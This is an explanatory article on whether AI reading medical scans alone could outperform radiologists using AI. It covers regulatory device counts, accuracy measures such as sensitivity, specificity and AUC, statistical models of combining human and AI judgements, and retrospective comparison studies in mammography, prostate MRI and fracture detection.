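# Could AI alone outperform radiologists working with AI, and what would that mean for medical practice?

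## What is being compared: unaided reading, AI-assisted reading and AI alone

Radiologists are doctors who interpret images of the inside of the body, including X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound, and mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Over the past decade, developers have trained neural networks on large collections of these images, and on some tasks the software now performs as well as radiologists or better. Hospitals mostly use it as an aid. The software marks or scores a scan, and a radiologist reviews both the scan and the software's output before making the final decision. Supporters of this arrangement expect the radiologist and software together to do better than either alone, but in some experiments the software alone was more accurate than radiologists who could see its output. How widely that result applies depends heavily on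 which ways of reading a scan are compared and what counts as accurate.

### From image to signed report

A scan begins with another doctor's request, usually with a line or two of clinical history. The radiologist may query the request or change how the technologist takes the images. The radiologist then looks through the images, compares them with earlier ones, considers the patient's history, and writes a report with findings, a likely diagnosis and often a recommendation. The radiologist signs the report and takes responsibility for it. History can change the likely diagnosis. A white patch on a chest X-ray suggests pneumonia in a patient who has had a fever for a week, but something more worrying in a smoker whose X-ray a year ago showed the same patch, smaller.

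Radiologists spend about a third of their working day reading images, according to the economist Joshua Gans, who draws on Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. They spend more of it overseeing examinations, talking to the treating doctors and occasionally to patients, teaching, and reviewing orders.

Current AI tools do parts of the reading. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), a table by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives a fair cross-section. It lists the 86 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized between April and June 2026, 59 of them in radiology. One product checks CT scans of the head's blood vessels for a blocked artery and sends an alert so that a radiologist opens that scan sooner. Another adds malignancy scores and a heatmap to a mammogram. Others outline brain structures and compute their volumes, or remove noise from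 an image before anyone looks at it. In nearly every description, a clinician then uses the output.

Writing reports is the newest task for AI in radiology. In June 2026, Aidoc announced an FDA breakthrough designation for software that drafts report text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not authorize the software's sale.

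Mousa wrote in 2025 that most radiology models answer one question about one kind of image, so a radiologist who wanted AI to cover a whole day's work would have to use dozens of them. Products have since broadened. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the FDA had cleared a tool that triages 14 conditions from a single CT scan. Even so, studies in which AI alone beats radiologists have usually tested one question, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer, and not the rest of a radiologist's job.

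### Hinton's forecast and the growth in devices

Software that helps read scans is older than the current wave of AI. The earliest radiology product on the FDA's list of AI devices is ImageChecker, from 1998, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). It performed computer-aided detection, marking suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to judge. False marks became a familiar nuisance because radiologists had to check and dismiss each one. The review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes the same burden with newer tools.

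Deep learning, in which a neural network learns visual patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, quickly raised expectations. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of its founders and later a Nobel laureate, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He called it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though in the fuller quotation in Inside Story he added that "it might be ten years." Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected.

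CheXNet followed a year later. According to Mousa, the model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a result without a specialist interpreting the image. IntuitionLabs describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. IDx-DR is not a radiology product, but its authorization showed that a US regulator would accept AI alone on at least one narrow question.

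The FDA's list then grew fast. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 18 authorizations in 2016 and 335 in 2025. The September 2026 version holds 1,614 devices, 1,230 of them in radiology, and none uses generative AI. When the FDA launched the list, it warned that it was not comprehensive, and some entries interpret nothing, such as CT scanners with AI built into their image processing. Authorization is also weak evidence that patients do better. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every device on the market by December 2025 and found only three that had been tested on outcomes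 such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

The number of radiologists practising in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. That 12 percent rise was only slightly faster than population growth, taking the number of radiologists per 100,000 people from 11.1 to 11.5. The number enrolled with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, as Imaging Technology News (2024) reported. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* projects 47,119 radiologists by 2055 even if training places stop growing. Caseloads grew faster than the workforce, rising 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

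Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. Headcounts bear only on the advice, because a country can employ more radiologists every year even if software reads its mammograms better than they do. Rising headcounts therefore don't show that Hinton was wrong about everything.

Hinton now calls the forecast "way early" and gives two reasons, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes from a June 2026 interview. The first is that cheaper reading led to more scans, not fewer radiologists. The second is that he had based his view of the whole profession on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to patients. Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities* (2026) reports that he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists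 consulted on the hard ones.

### Ways of dividing the reading

Hospitals can share the reading between doctor and software in many ways, and the amount of human judgement shrinks from one to the next.

In unaided reading, a radiologist interprets the scan without any AI output. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists do this independently for each woman, which is called double reading.

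In AI-assisted reading, one radiologist is in charge of each scan and sees the AI's output, which may be marks on the image, a score or a heatmap. The radiologist overrides the AI when the final report contradicts that output.

AI can also act as an independent second reader, with a rule for what happens when it and the radiologist disagree. The 2026 review describes a simulation by Ng and colleagues on more than 280,000 mammography examinations, in which a second radiologist read the scan only if the AI disagreed with the first. This removed up to 87 percent of second human readings while maintaining screening performance. A more cautious version keeps both human readers and sends a scan to an arbitrator when they have cleared it but the AI has flagged it.

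In autonomous triage, the AI reports clearly normal scans by itself and passes the rest to radiologists. According to Blake, a certificate of September 2026 allows one product to do this for breast screening in 32 European countries. Autonomous triage is one example of a division of cases, in which a set rule sends each scan to the AI alone, to a radiologist, or to both.

At the far end is AI alone on every case, with no radiologist judging any scan.

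Human-plus-AI teams can fail for different reasons. AI-assisted reading depends on how well a radiologist uses the AI's advice on each scan. In autonomous triage, no radiologist reviews the scans the AI clears, so the outcome for those scans depends on whether the triage rule picks the right ones. An experiment showing that radiologists use AI advice badly is therefore strong evidence about AI-assisted reading but weak evidence about autonomous triage.

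### Keeping score

Most measures in this literature come from a four-cell table. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A reader examines mammograms from 1,000 women, ten of whom have breast cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Reported as normal | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the reader flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears, 891 of 990, or 90 percent. The recall rate is the share of all the women whom the programme calls back, 107 of 1,000, or 10.7 percent. Only 8 of those 107 have cancer. This doesn't mean the reader was careless, because when a disease is rare, even a small error rate among the many healthy people produces more false alarms than there are cases.

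For the same reason, a plain error rate is close to useless in screening. Knowable Magazine puts the average error rate for human reading of diagnostic images at an estimated 3 to 5 percent. A program that reported every mammogram in the table as normal would be wrong on only 1 percent of them but would find no cancers.

The two women whose cancers were missed show why a study needs a good reference standard, which is whatever it treats as the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy, follow-up over time, or the verdict of an expert panel. Women whom the reader recalls may have a biopsy, but if the reader clears a woman who has cancer, it is discovered later or not at all. A missed cancer discovered before the next screening round is called an interval cancer. A study without follow-up would count only the eight cancers that were found and report a sensitivity of 100 percent. If an expert panel works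 only from the same image, a cancer that none of its members can see counts as absent, and an AI that correctly flagged it is scored as wrong.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how suspicious a mammogram must look before the reader recalls the woman. Suppose an AI reads the same 1,000 mammograms, catches nine of the ten cancers and recalls 150 healthy women. It has found one more cancer but raised 51 more false alarms, and whether that makes it better depends partly on how one weighs a missed cancer against a needless recall.

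Researchers often avoid this problem by using the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a reader or system scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. In the example there are 10 × 990 = 9,900 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 means the cancer got the higher score in 8,910 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC averages over all possible cutoffs, including ones no hospital would use, so a system with a higher AUC can still do worse at the cutoff a hospital does use.

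A study from the Prostate Imaging–Cancer AI consortium, summarised in the 2026 review, reported both kinds of measure. Sixty-one readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations with and without AI. Assistance raised their AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. At a fixed threshold, it raised sensitivity from 94.3 to 96.8 percent and specificity from 46.7 to 50.1 percent, so there was no trade-off between the two. This comparison does not show whether the AI alone would have done better still.

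### Three claims under one headline

"AI beats radiologists" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that AI alone beats the average unaided radiologist. To test it, researchers run the AI on a set of past scans with a reliable reference standard and have radiologists read the same scans without help. CheXNet's result is of this type. An AI can beat the average of thirty radiologists and still lose to the best ten. Radiologists who read test cases without the patient's history or earlier scans also have less information than usual. And a hospital that has already bought the software is not choosing between it and an unaided radiologist, because its radiologists can use it.

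A more surprising claim is that AI alone beats a radiologist using that same AI. Testing it takes an experiment that scores AI-assisted reading and AI alone on the same scans, against the same reference standard. The claim is surprising because a radiologist could always match the AI by copying its answers. A radiologist who ends up less accurate than the AI must have introduced more errors than they fixed by overriding it. For example, if the AI reads 920 of 1,000 scans correctly and the radiologist overrides it on 60, fixing 20 errors and introducing 40, the assisted reading gets 900 right. Such a result reflects how radiologists use the AI's advice as much as how accurate the AI is.

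The strongest claim is that AI alone outperforms every possible way of combining it with a radiologist. No single experiment can establish this, because there are always untried ways of dividing the cases between them. One combination that outperforms the AI is enough to refute it. Repeated failures by well-designed teams could support the claim, as could a good argument that the radiologist has nothing to add on the scans in question.

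Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine an example of why that last condition is hard to meet. In his example, an AI detects 95 percent of the lung nodules on chest CT and radiologists detect 90 percent. Langlotz expects the radiologist to catch some of the 5 percent that the AI missed, because the two make different kinds of mistakes, whereas some people would conclude from these figures that the AI should take over.

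The example supports less than it seems to. Out of 100 nodules, the radiologist might catch all five of the AI's misses or none of them, and we can't tell which from the two detection rates alone. Flagging everything that either one flags would also combine their false alarms. Otherwise, a person or a rule has to distinguish the radiologist's correct disagreements with the AI from the mistaken ones. When a team is more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone, researchers call it complementarity, and there are formal results on when it is possible.

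So if AI alone beat AI-assisted reading in an experiment, a hospital could take that result as a reason to remove radiologists from the task, or as a reason to stop showing them the AI's output and instead divide the cases between them and the AI.

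## Theory: when a radiologist's judgement adds to an AI's and when it subtracts

Even when an AI reads a certain kind of scan better than a hospital's radiologists do, adding a radiologist's opinion can improve accuracy if the two make different mistakes and someone weighs their opinions sensibly. A simple model shows how different the mistakes have to be and how much bad weighting reduces accuracy.

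### Two noisy readings of one scan

Suppose every reader, human or software, gives each scan a single score for how suspicious it looks. Diseased scans score higher on average than healthy ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. Let d be the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, so that a reader with a d of 0 does no better than chance.

Radiologists produce something like this score when researchers ask them to rate scans on a scale starting at "definitely normal", as in the ratings of 109 CT images that Hanley and McNeil (1982) analysed. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC is the share of a standard normal distribution below d/√2. For example, a hypothetical AI with a d of 2.5 would have an AUC of 0.961, while a radiologist with a d of 1.5 would have an AUC of 0.856, which is a wide gap.

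Let r be the correlation between the AI's errors and the radiologist's. At r = 0, the radiologist is no more likely to misread a healthy scan that the AI misreads than any other healthy scan. At r = 1, they always err together. Metz and Shen (1992), in *Gains in Accuracy from Replicated Readings of Diagnostic Images*, used this kind of model to predict how much accuracy improves when the same images are read repeatedly. They split the variation in scores into differences among cases, among readers, and among repeated readings by one reader. Averaging several readings reduces the variation that comes from readers, but not the variation that comes from cases, such as a healthy breast that looks like cancer to everybody.

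To combine the two scores, multiply each by a weight and add them. With weights w1 for the AI and w2 for the radiologist, the distance between the groups becomes w1·d1 + w2·d2, and the spread becomes √(w1² + w2² + 2·r·w1·w2). The strength of the combination is the distance divided by the spread. Equal weights, a plain average, give

(d1 + d2) / √(2 + 2r)

The ratio is largest when the AI's weight is d1 − r·d2 and the radiologist's is d2 − r·d1. Those weights give the best combined strength:

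√[(d1² + d2² − 2·r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²)]

In the example, the AI alone has a strength of 2.50 and an AUC of 0.961. The combinations have the following strengths, with AUC in brackets.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weights, AI to radiologist | Best combination | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 3 | 2.92 (0.980) | 2.83 (0.977) |
| 0.4 | 3.8 to 1 | 2.56 (0.965) | 2.39 (0.955) |
| 0.5 | 7 to 1 | 2.52 (0.962) | 2.31 (0.949) |
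| 0.6 | 1 to 0 | 2.50 (0.961) | 2.24 (0.943) |

A plain average of the radiologist's and the AI's scores beats the AI alone only when the correlation between their errors, r, is below 0.28. The margin is comfortable when the errors are unrelated. At r = 0.5, the best combination gives the AI's score seven times the weight of the radiologist's, and it beats the AI by a margin few studies could detect.

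The plain average at r = 0.5 still raises the radiologist's AUC from 0.856 to 0.949. A trial comparing AI-assisted with unaided reading could therefore correctly report a large benefit even though the AI alone would have done better. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of research on people working with AI, that naively combining human and AI judgements often does worse than the stronger partner alone. Most of the experiments behind that conclusion used simple classifiers older than today's models.

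The radiologist adds nothing at r = 0.6, which is the ratio of the two strengths (1.5 divided by 2.5). Above that, the formula's result rises again, reaching 2.64 at r = 0.8, because the best weight for the radiologist's score becomes negative. Subtracting some of that score cancels errors that both readers share. A computer can do this with two recorded scores, but it's hard to see how a radiologist could do it to their own opinion.

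A lot depends on the value of r. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2022) derived the same break-even condition and estimated the correlations using 4,800 noisy images of everyday things such as bears, boats and ovens. Errors correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a neural network, but at about 0.7 between two people. If those figures held for scans, an AI no better than a radiologist would make a better second reader than another radiologist. Two radiologists with a d of 1.5 each would reach 1.63 together, whereas a radiologist and an equally strong AI would reach 1.79. It is unclear whether the figures do hold for scans, because noisy images of everyday things are a poor stand-in for mammograms.

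### Counting the same evidence twice

The best weights depend on r, but people tend to ignore it and treat overlapping opinions as independent, an error called correlation neglect. In the example, a radiologist who knows exactly how good both readers are but makes this error will use the 5 to 3 weighting whatever r is. At r = 0.5 that gives a strength of 2.43, which is lower than the AI's alone. The radiologist takes agreement as confirmation when much of it comes from both readers having looked at the same thing.

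*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can get. In its example, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and the AI and the doctor each flag 70 percent of the patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent. But if the AI and the doctor always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who neglects the correlation would still believe it was 83.1 percent.

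Some evidence suggests that radiologists make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which radiologists neglected the correlation and also gave the AI too little weight.

In Amin and colleagues' general theory, the effect of showing someone an AI's output equals the value of the new information it contains minus a penalty for using it badly. The penalty is zero for someone who reasons perfectly, so AI advice can never make their decisions worse. For anyone else, it does so when the penalty exceeds the value of the information.

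In the model, the human and the AI each average some of the clues from a large pool of clues about the patient. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps a human who neglects the correlation between their own judgement and the AI's. If it is above one half, a weak AI makes that human's decisions worse, and the AI is worth showing only if its quality passes a certain threshold.

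Their formulas also give the conditions under which the assisted human beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Here quality is measured by precision, which is proportional to d², and the human's own evidence is assumed to be worth as much as the background knowledge available before anyone looks. At an overlap of 0.45, the assisted human is best until the AI is about 1.5 times as precise as the human. At 0.67, this holds only while the AI is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise. At 0.75 or above, the best choice is always the human alone or the AI alone.

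Amin and colleagues give an expert and an AI reading the same X-ray as an example of high redundancy, which counts against AI-assisted reading. They also conclude that as AI systems improve, AI alone eventually outperforms people working with AI. That conclusion assumes people never get better at using the AI's advice, and the model includes only one kind of mistake, correlation neglect. They don't measure the overlap between radiologists' and AI's information, so we can't yet use the theory to tell which side of these thresholds a given hospital is on.

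### What the radiologist knows and the AI doesn't

The clue model also explains why the break-even point is r = 0.6. Since d² is proportional to the number of clues a reader uses, strengths of 2.5 and 1.5 correspond to, say, 25 clues for the AI and nine for the radiologist. If the AI uses all nine of the radiologist's clues, the correlation between their errors is exactly 0.6. If it uses only six of them, the correlation is 0.4, and the radiologist has three clues that the AI doesn't use.

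A radiologist's private information might be the patient's history, last year's scan, or the question the referring doctor wanted answered. An AI given only today's chest X-ray can't take into account that the patch on it was smaller a year ago. Even if the AI is far better than the radiologist at judging the image itself, that information could still improve its assessment.

Suppose the AI also gets the earlier scan and the notes, and can use the three clues it was missing. With 28 clues, its strength rises from 2.50 to 2.65, and the radiologist adds nothing because they no longer know anything the AI doesn't. The AI alone also beats the best team from before, which reached 2.56, because it can weigh each clue separately, whereas the team could only blend two summary scores.

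According to Amin and colleagues, giving an AI a wider range of data changes the overlap, while making it better at using the same kind of data leaves the overlap roughly unchanged. So the records the software can open are probably a better guide to how long radiologists will keep adding to its readings than its accuracy on images. Some information will be hard to feed in, such as what a surgeon mentions on the phone or how ill the patient looks on the table, but a radiologist reading a stack of screening mammograms doesn't have much of that either.

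A study that withholds patients' histories and earlier scans from radiologists removes the main information they could add, so it probably understates how well radiologists working with AI could perform. If the hospital's software can read those records too, the study also understates the AI's performance.

### Deciding who reads which scan

In the cases considered so far, the radiologist and the AI both score every scan. If the hospital instead divides the scans between them, it avoids the problem of weighting their scores, but it needs a good rule for deciding who reads which scans.

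*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that combining a radiologist's judgement with an AI's is hard without data on how the two readers' errors relate. Suppose both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the scans each calls 70 percent likely to be diseased, 70 percent are. Call a rule for combining them reliable if it can never be less accurate than the weaker reader. Under the theorem, every reliable rule amounts to following the same reader every time, except on cases that one reader can identify as obvious. Being very confident isn't enough to make a case obvious in this sense.

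The theorem no longer applies if a hospital collects past scans with known diagnoses that both the AI and its radiologists have scored. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* fits Steyvers and colleagues' model to data of this kind, learning the strengths of the human and the AI and the correlation between their judgements.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) uses a single curve, V(x), to determine when AI should decide alone. V(x) is how often people answer correctly after seeing x, the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes. Accepting the AI's answer is correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than that, the AI should decide alone, and if it is higher, the case should go to a person. Someone who reasoned perfectly would never be bypassed, because they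 could always copy the AI, so under this rule only people's mistakes in using AI advice justify automation.

An experiment tested the approach on online volunteers who judged whether factual statements were true, with GPT-4o as the AI. When the AI gave a statement a 24 percent chance of being true, following it would have been right 76 percent of the time, while the participants were right about 73 percent of the time. When the AI gave a 50 percent chance, following it would have been right half the time, and the participants were right 62 percent of the time. The best rule therefore let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33 or above 69 percent, and left the rest to people.

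This division of cases was 74.9 percent accurate, against 73.3 for the AI alone, 72.3 for people who saw the AI's probability on every statement, and 68.9 for people who did not see it. Hiding the AI's probability on the statements that went to people gave 74.7 percent accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best rule. So nearly all the gain came from choosing whether a person or the AI judged each statement, rather than from having them work on the same one.

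Agarwal and colleagues then recalculated the best rule for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The share of statements going to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the gain over AI alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

Carrying these numbers over to radiology would be a mistake. The participants were laypeople, and their errors were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, an assumption that usually fails when errors are strongly correlated. If a radiologist and the AI find the same scans difficult, sending the radiologist the ones the AI is unsure about will help less than it did in the fact-checking experiment.

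The analysis so far leaves out the radiologist's time. A radiologist who improves the reading of a scan may not improve it enough to justify the time spent. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, include a penalty for each human consultation. For each case, their system chooses whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the AI's. What to show matters because people's answers depend on how the advice is presented. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better when told only that the AI had passed them the case, without seeing its prediction.

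One of their tests used recorded readings by 159 radiologists of 324 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the system chose between AI alone, unaided reading and AI-assisted reading. The score was 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the truth, less a penalty for consulting a radiologist. With no penalty, the system sent about 94 percent of X-rays to a radiologist when looking for airspace opacity (lung that looks white because something other than air fills it), and about 79 percent when looking for abnormalities in the outline of the heart and central chest. With a penalty of 0.02, those shares fell to 54 and 1.5 percent. At 0.05 they were 8 percent and zero, and at 0.10 the system sent no X-rays to a radiologist.

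The two findings differ because radiologists improved the AI's score on only one of them. For airspace opacity, consulting radiologists without a penalty raised the score from the AI's 0.697 to 0.795, so they were worth consulting even with a sizeable penalty. For the heart and central chest, the score was 0.768 with or without them. The test set had only 65 X-rays, so the exact shares mean little, and 1.5 percent is a single X-ray. But the pattern suggests that a hospital should set a separate rule for each finding on when to consult radiologists, and that the right rule depends on how busy they are.

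### Is radiology like chess?

Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) suggests that radiology may resemble chess, where it takes skill to recognise when a human can improve the machine's play. In 2005, after engines had overtaken the best players, an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Teams of people and engines did better than engines alone, and two amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines.

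It's a real example of complementarity, but it didn't last, because engines kept improving while people didn't. Today a player who overrules a top engine is usually making a mistake. The model predicts this. With the radiologist's strength held at 1.5 and the correlation at 0.4, the best combination's advantage over the AI alone shrinks as the AI gets stronger, reaching zero when the AI's d is 3.75.

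Chess is also a poor guide because both players see the whole board. A human can contribute only better judgement of the same evidence, and software tends to catch up with humans at that. Radiologists, however, can know things that are not in the image. The 2005 winners also decided when to consult which engine and how long to think, which is closer to dividing cases between human and AI than to a radiologist glancing at a heatmap on every scan.

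### What the model leaves out

A single d averages over everything a reader sees. An AI with a d of 2.5 for breast cancer in general could be close to guessing on one uncommon type of tumour, with little effect on the average. A radiologist who recognises that type would be valuable there even if, by the formula, they add nothing overall. Estimating r for that type would also take a long time, because at ten cancers per 1,000 women, 10,000 mammograms contain about 100 cancers, and perhaps one or two of the uncommon type.

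The model also treats the AI's strength as fixed. Suppose a new scanner produces images unlike the ones the AI learned from, and its d drops from 2.5 to 1.0 without anyone noticing. If r is still 0.5, the seven-to-one weighting that was best before now gives a combined d of 1.13, well below the radiologist's 1.5. The plain average gives 1.44. Equal weights therefore reduce accuracy when the AI is working normally but limit the loss when it fails, which is a decent argument for giving radiologists more weight than the formula does. The argument is stronger if radiologists can tell when the AI is failing, and weaker if they have come to rely on it.

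Finally, AUC and plain accuracy don't reflect that a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall. If a programme considers one missed cancer as bad as 20 needless recalls, it should recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A radiologist's opinion is then most likely to change the decision on scans near 5 percent. A programme that copied the fact-checking rule and sent radiologists only the cases between 33 and 69 percent would leave almost every mammogram to the AI, including all the scans near 5 percent.

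## Tests of AI reading images by itself

Researchers usually measure an AI's accuracy on scans that hospitals took months or years earlier. They choose scans whose outcome they already know, run the software without giving it the outcome, and set a threshold above which its score counts as positive. For comparison, they either use the reports radiologists wrote at the time or ask a panel of radiologists to read the scans again. Unlike the original radiologists, panel members have no queue of other work, but they often can't look up the patient's history or earlier scans.

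Tests of AI reading images by itself are cheap because no patient's treatment depends on the result, and they make up most of the literature. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*. Of these, 18 were retrospective or cross-sectional, and none tracked what happened to patients. The paper also cites an earlier review of 535 deep-learning studies, only 31 percent of which tested the software on outside data. Where that review could compare results on internal and outside data, performance was 6 percent lower on outside data on average and 44 percent lower in the worst case.

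### How the set-up can favour either side

Cancer is so rare in screening that researchers often add cancer cases to the test set. In one mammography study that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed, half of the 500 women had cancer. The AI's AUC was 0.93 and the consultant radiologists' was 0.90, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding cancers doesn't by itself change the AUC, but choosing obvious cancers and plainly normal breasts raises it for both AI and radiologists. Radiologists who suspect that half the women have cancer may also recall more of them than they would at work.

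The choice of cases sometimes nearly determines the result. Mukherjee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic built a model to find pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken before the tumour was visible. It did better than radiologists in a test on 493 patients, 63 of them with scans from that early stage, according to HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026). The reference standard is excellent because it comes from what later happened to the patients. But radiologists are bound to do badly on a test made of cancers that people can't see. The result is good evidence that software can detect something radiologists miss, but it is weak evidence about whether software reads ordinary abdominal CTs better than radiologists do.

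A reference standard based on another radiologist's opinion is very noisy. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), two board-certified radiologists gave the same answer on only 111 of 150 chest X-rays. If one radiologist's answers had been the reference standard, the other would have scored 74 percent. Software trained on the first radiologist's reports might well have scored higher, partly by reproducing that radiologist's habits.

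Fractures allow a stricter test because CT often shows breaks that an X-ray doesn't. In a French study of 94 patients with X-rays of the pelvis, hip or limbs, included in a review by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues, researchers used CT to determine who had a fracture. The radiologist had a sensitivity of 92 percent and a specificity of 88 percent, compared with 82 and 69 percent for the AI alone. In a Spanish emergency-department study, three radiologists set the reference standard by consensus, using further imaging or clinical data when needed. The AI found 42 of 48 fractures and an expert radiologist found 37, though that difference could be due to chance. The two studies used different software and patients, so their opposite results can't be attributed to CT alone, and the French sample was small.

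Accuracy also varies a lot between bones. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, found that AUCs for hip fractures were typically between 0.91 and 0.99, but that the software was less sensitive than attending radiologists on X-rays of the neck and spine. This may be partly because researchers train the software on X-rays but check its readings against CT scans, which can show fractures that the X-rays don't.

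The result also depends on which doctors the AI is compared with. On chest X-rays in the Spanish study, the AI's sensitivity was 64.4 percent, higher than the emergency physicians' 49.2 percent but lower than an expert radiologist's 83.9 percent.

The threshold for flagging an image can make either AI or radiologists look better. One South Korean study ran commercial software on 10,285 chest X-rays that included ten lung cancers. The software found nine and radiologists found six. The software also flagged 3.1 percent of the healthy people (about 320 false alarms), while radiologists flagged 0.3 percent (about 30). With only ten cancers, the difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, unlike the difference in false alarms. Radiologists might also have found nine cancers if they had flagged ten times as many people.

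*Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a starker example, from 100 CT scans of trauma patients, 42 of whom had a bowel injury. Two models had the same AUC, 0.64. One flagged 38 of the 42 injured patients and 39 of the 58 uninjured ones, while the other flagged 17 injured and 7 uninjured patients. The first model would do better in a comparison with radiologists on sensitivity alone, and the second in one on specificity alone.

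### Systems that look for one disease

Most of the software that has beaten radiologists looks for a single disease. In *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a model that finds lung nodules and judges whether they are malignant had an AUC of 0.975 on 481 patients. Twenty radiologists, with four readings per patient, averaged 0.89. The model also did better in another comparison where earlier CT scans were available, so a lack of earlier scans doesn't explain the whole gap. But the comparisons with radiologists used parts of the study's main test set, not the independent cohort on which the researchers also ran the model.

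SCARLET-1, the largest recent test of this kind, ran AI alone on prostate MRI, whereas the 61-reader prostate MRI experiment compared radiologists with and without AI. Hall (2026) reports in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* that Saha and colleagues trained the system on 18,471 examinations and tested it on three groups of men from outside the training data. The AUC was 0.86 in a diagnostic group of 476 men, and 0.89 and 0.84 in screening groups of 1,108 and 390 men.

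Hall also reports that in two of the groups, the AI agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis about 15 percentage points more often than unassisted radiologists did (83 against 67.4 percent in the diagnostic group). Saha and colleagues still describe the AI as comparable to standard radiology readings. That caution seems right, because results differed between groups when they fixed a threshold with high specificity. In the larger screening group, the AI found about 26 percent more high-grade cancers than radiologists but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller one, it found about as many cancers and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19 percent. A hospital that adopted the published threshold could therefore see either result, and Saha and colleagues recommend that each site test the system on its own patients first.

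Image quality is one reason results differ between sites. In another prostate MRI study in the review by Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues, a model's AUC was 0.63 on lower-quality examinations and 0.71 on the others. Radiologists did no worse on the lower-quality examinations.

### Reading the whole examination

A radiologist reading an abdominal CT checks every organ, whatever the referring doctor was worried about. To do the same with one system, developers have moved to foundation models, which are trained on a very large and varied set of images and can handle many tasks. Aidoc's FDA-cleared triage tool for 14 conditions runs on one, according to ITN's *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026).

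Merlin, a model whose developers include Stanford researchers, covers far more conditions. The developers tested it on over 50,000 abdominal CT scans that were not in its training data. Its AUC averaged about 0.81 across 692 diagnosis codes, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*. That is well below the AUCs of the best single-disease systems. Diagnosis codes are also an imprecise reference standard, since a code can record something that the scan doesn't show.

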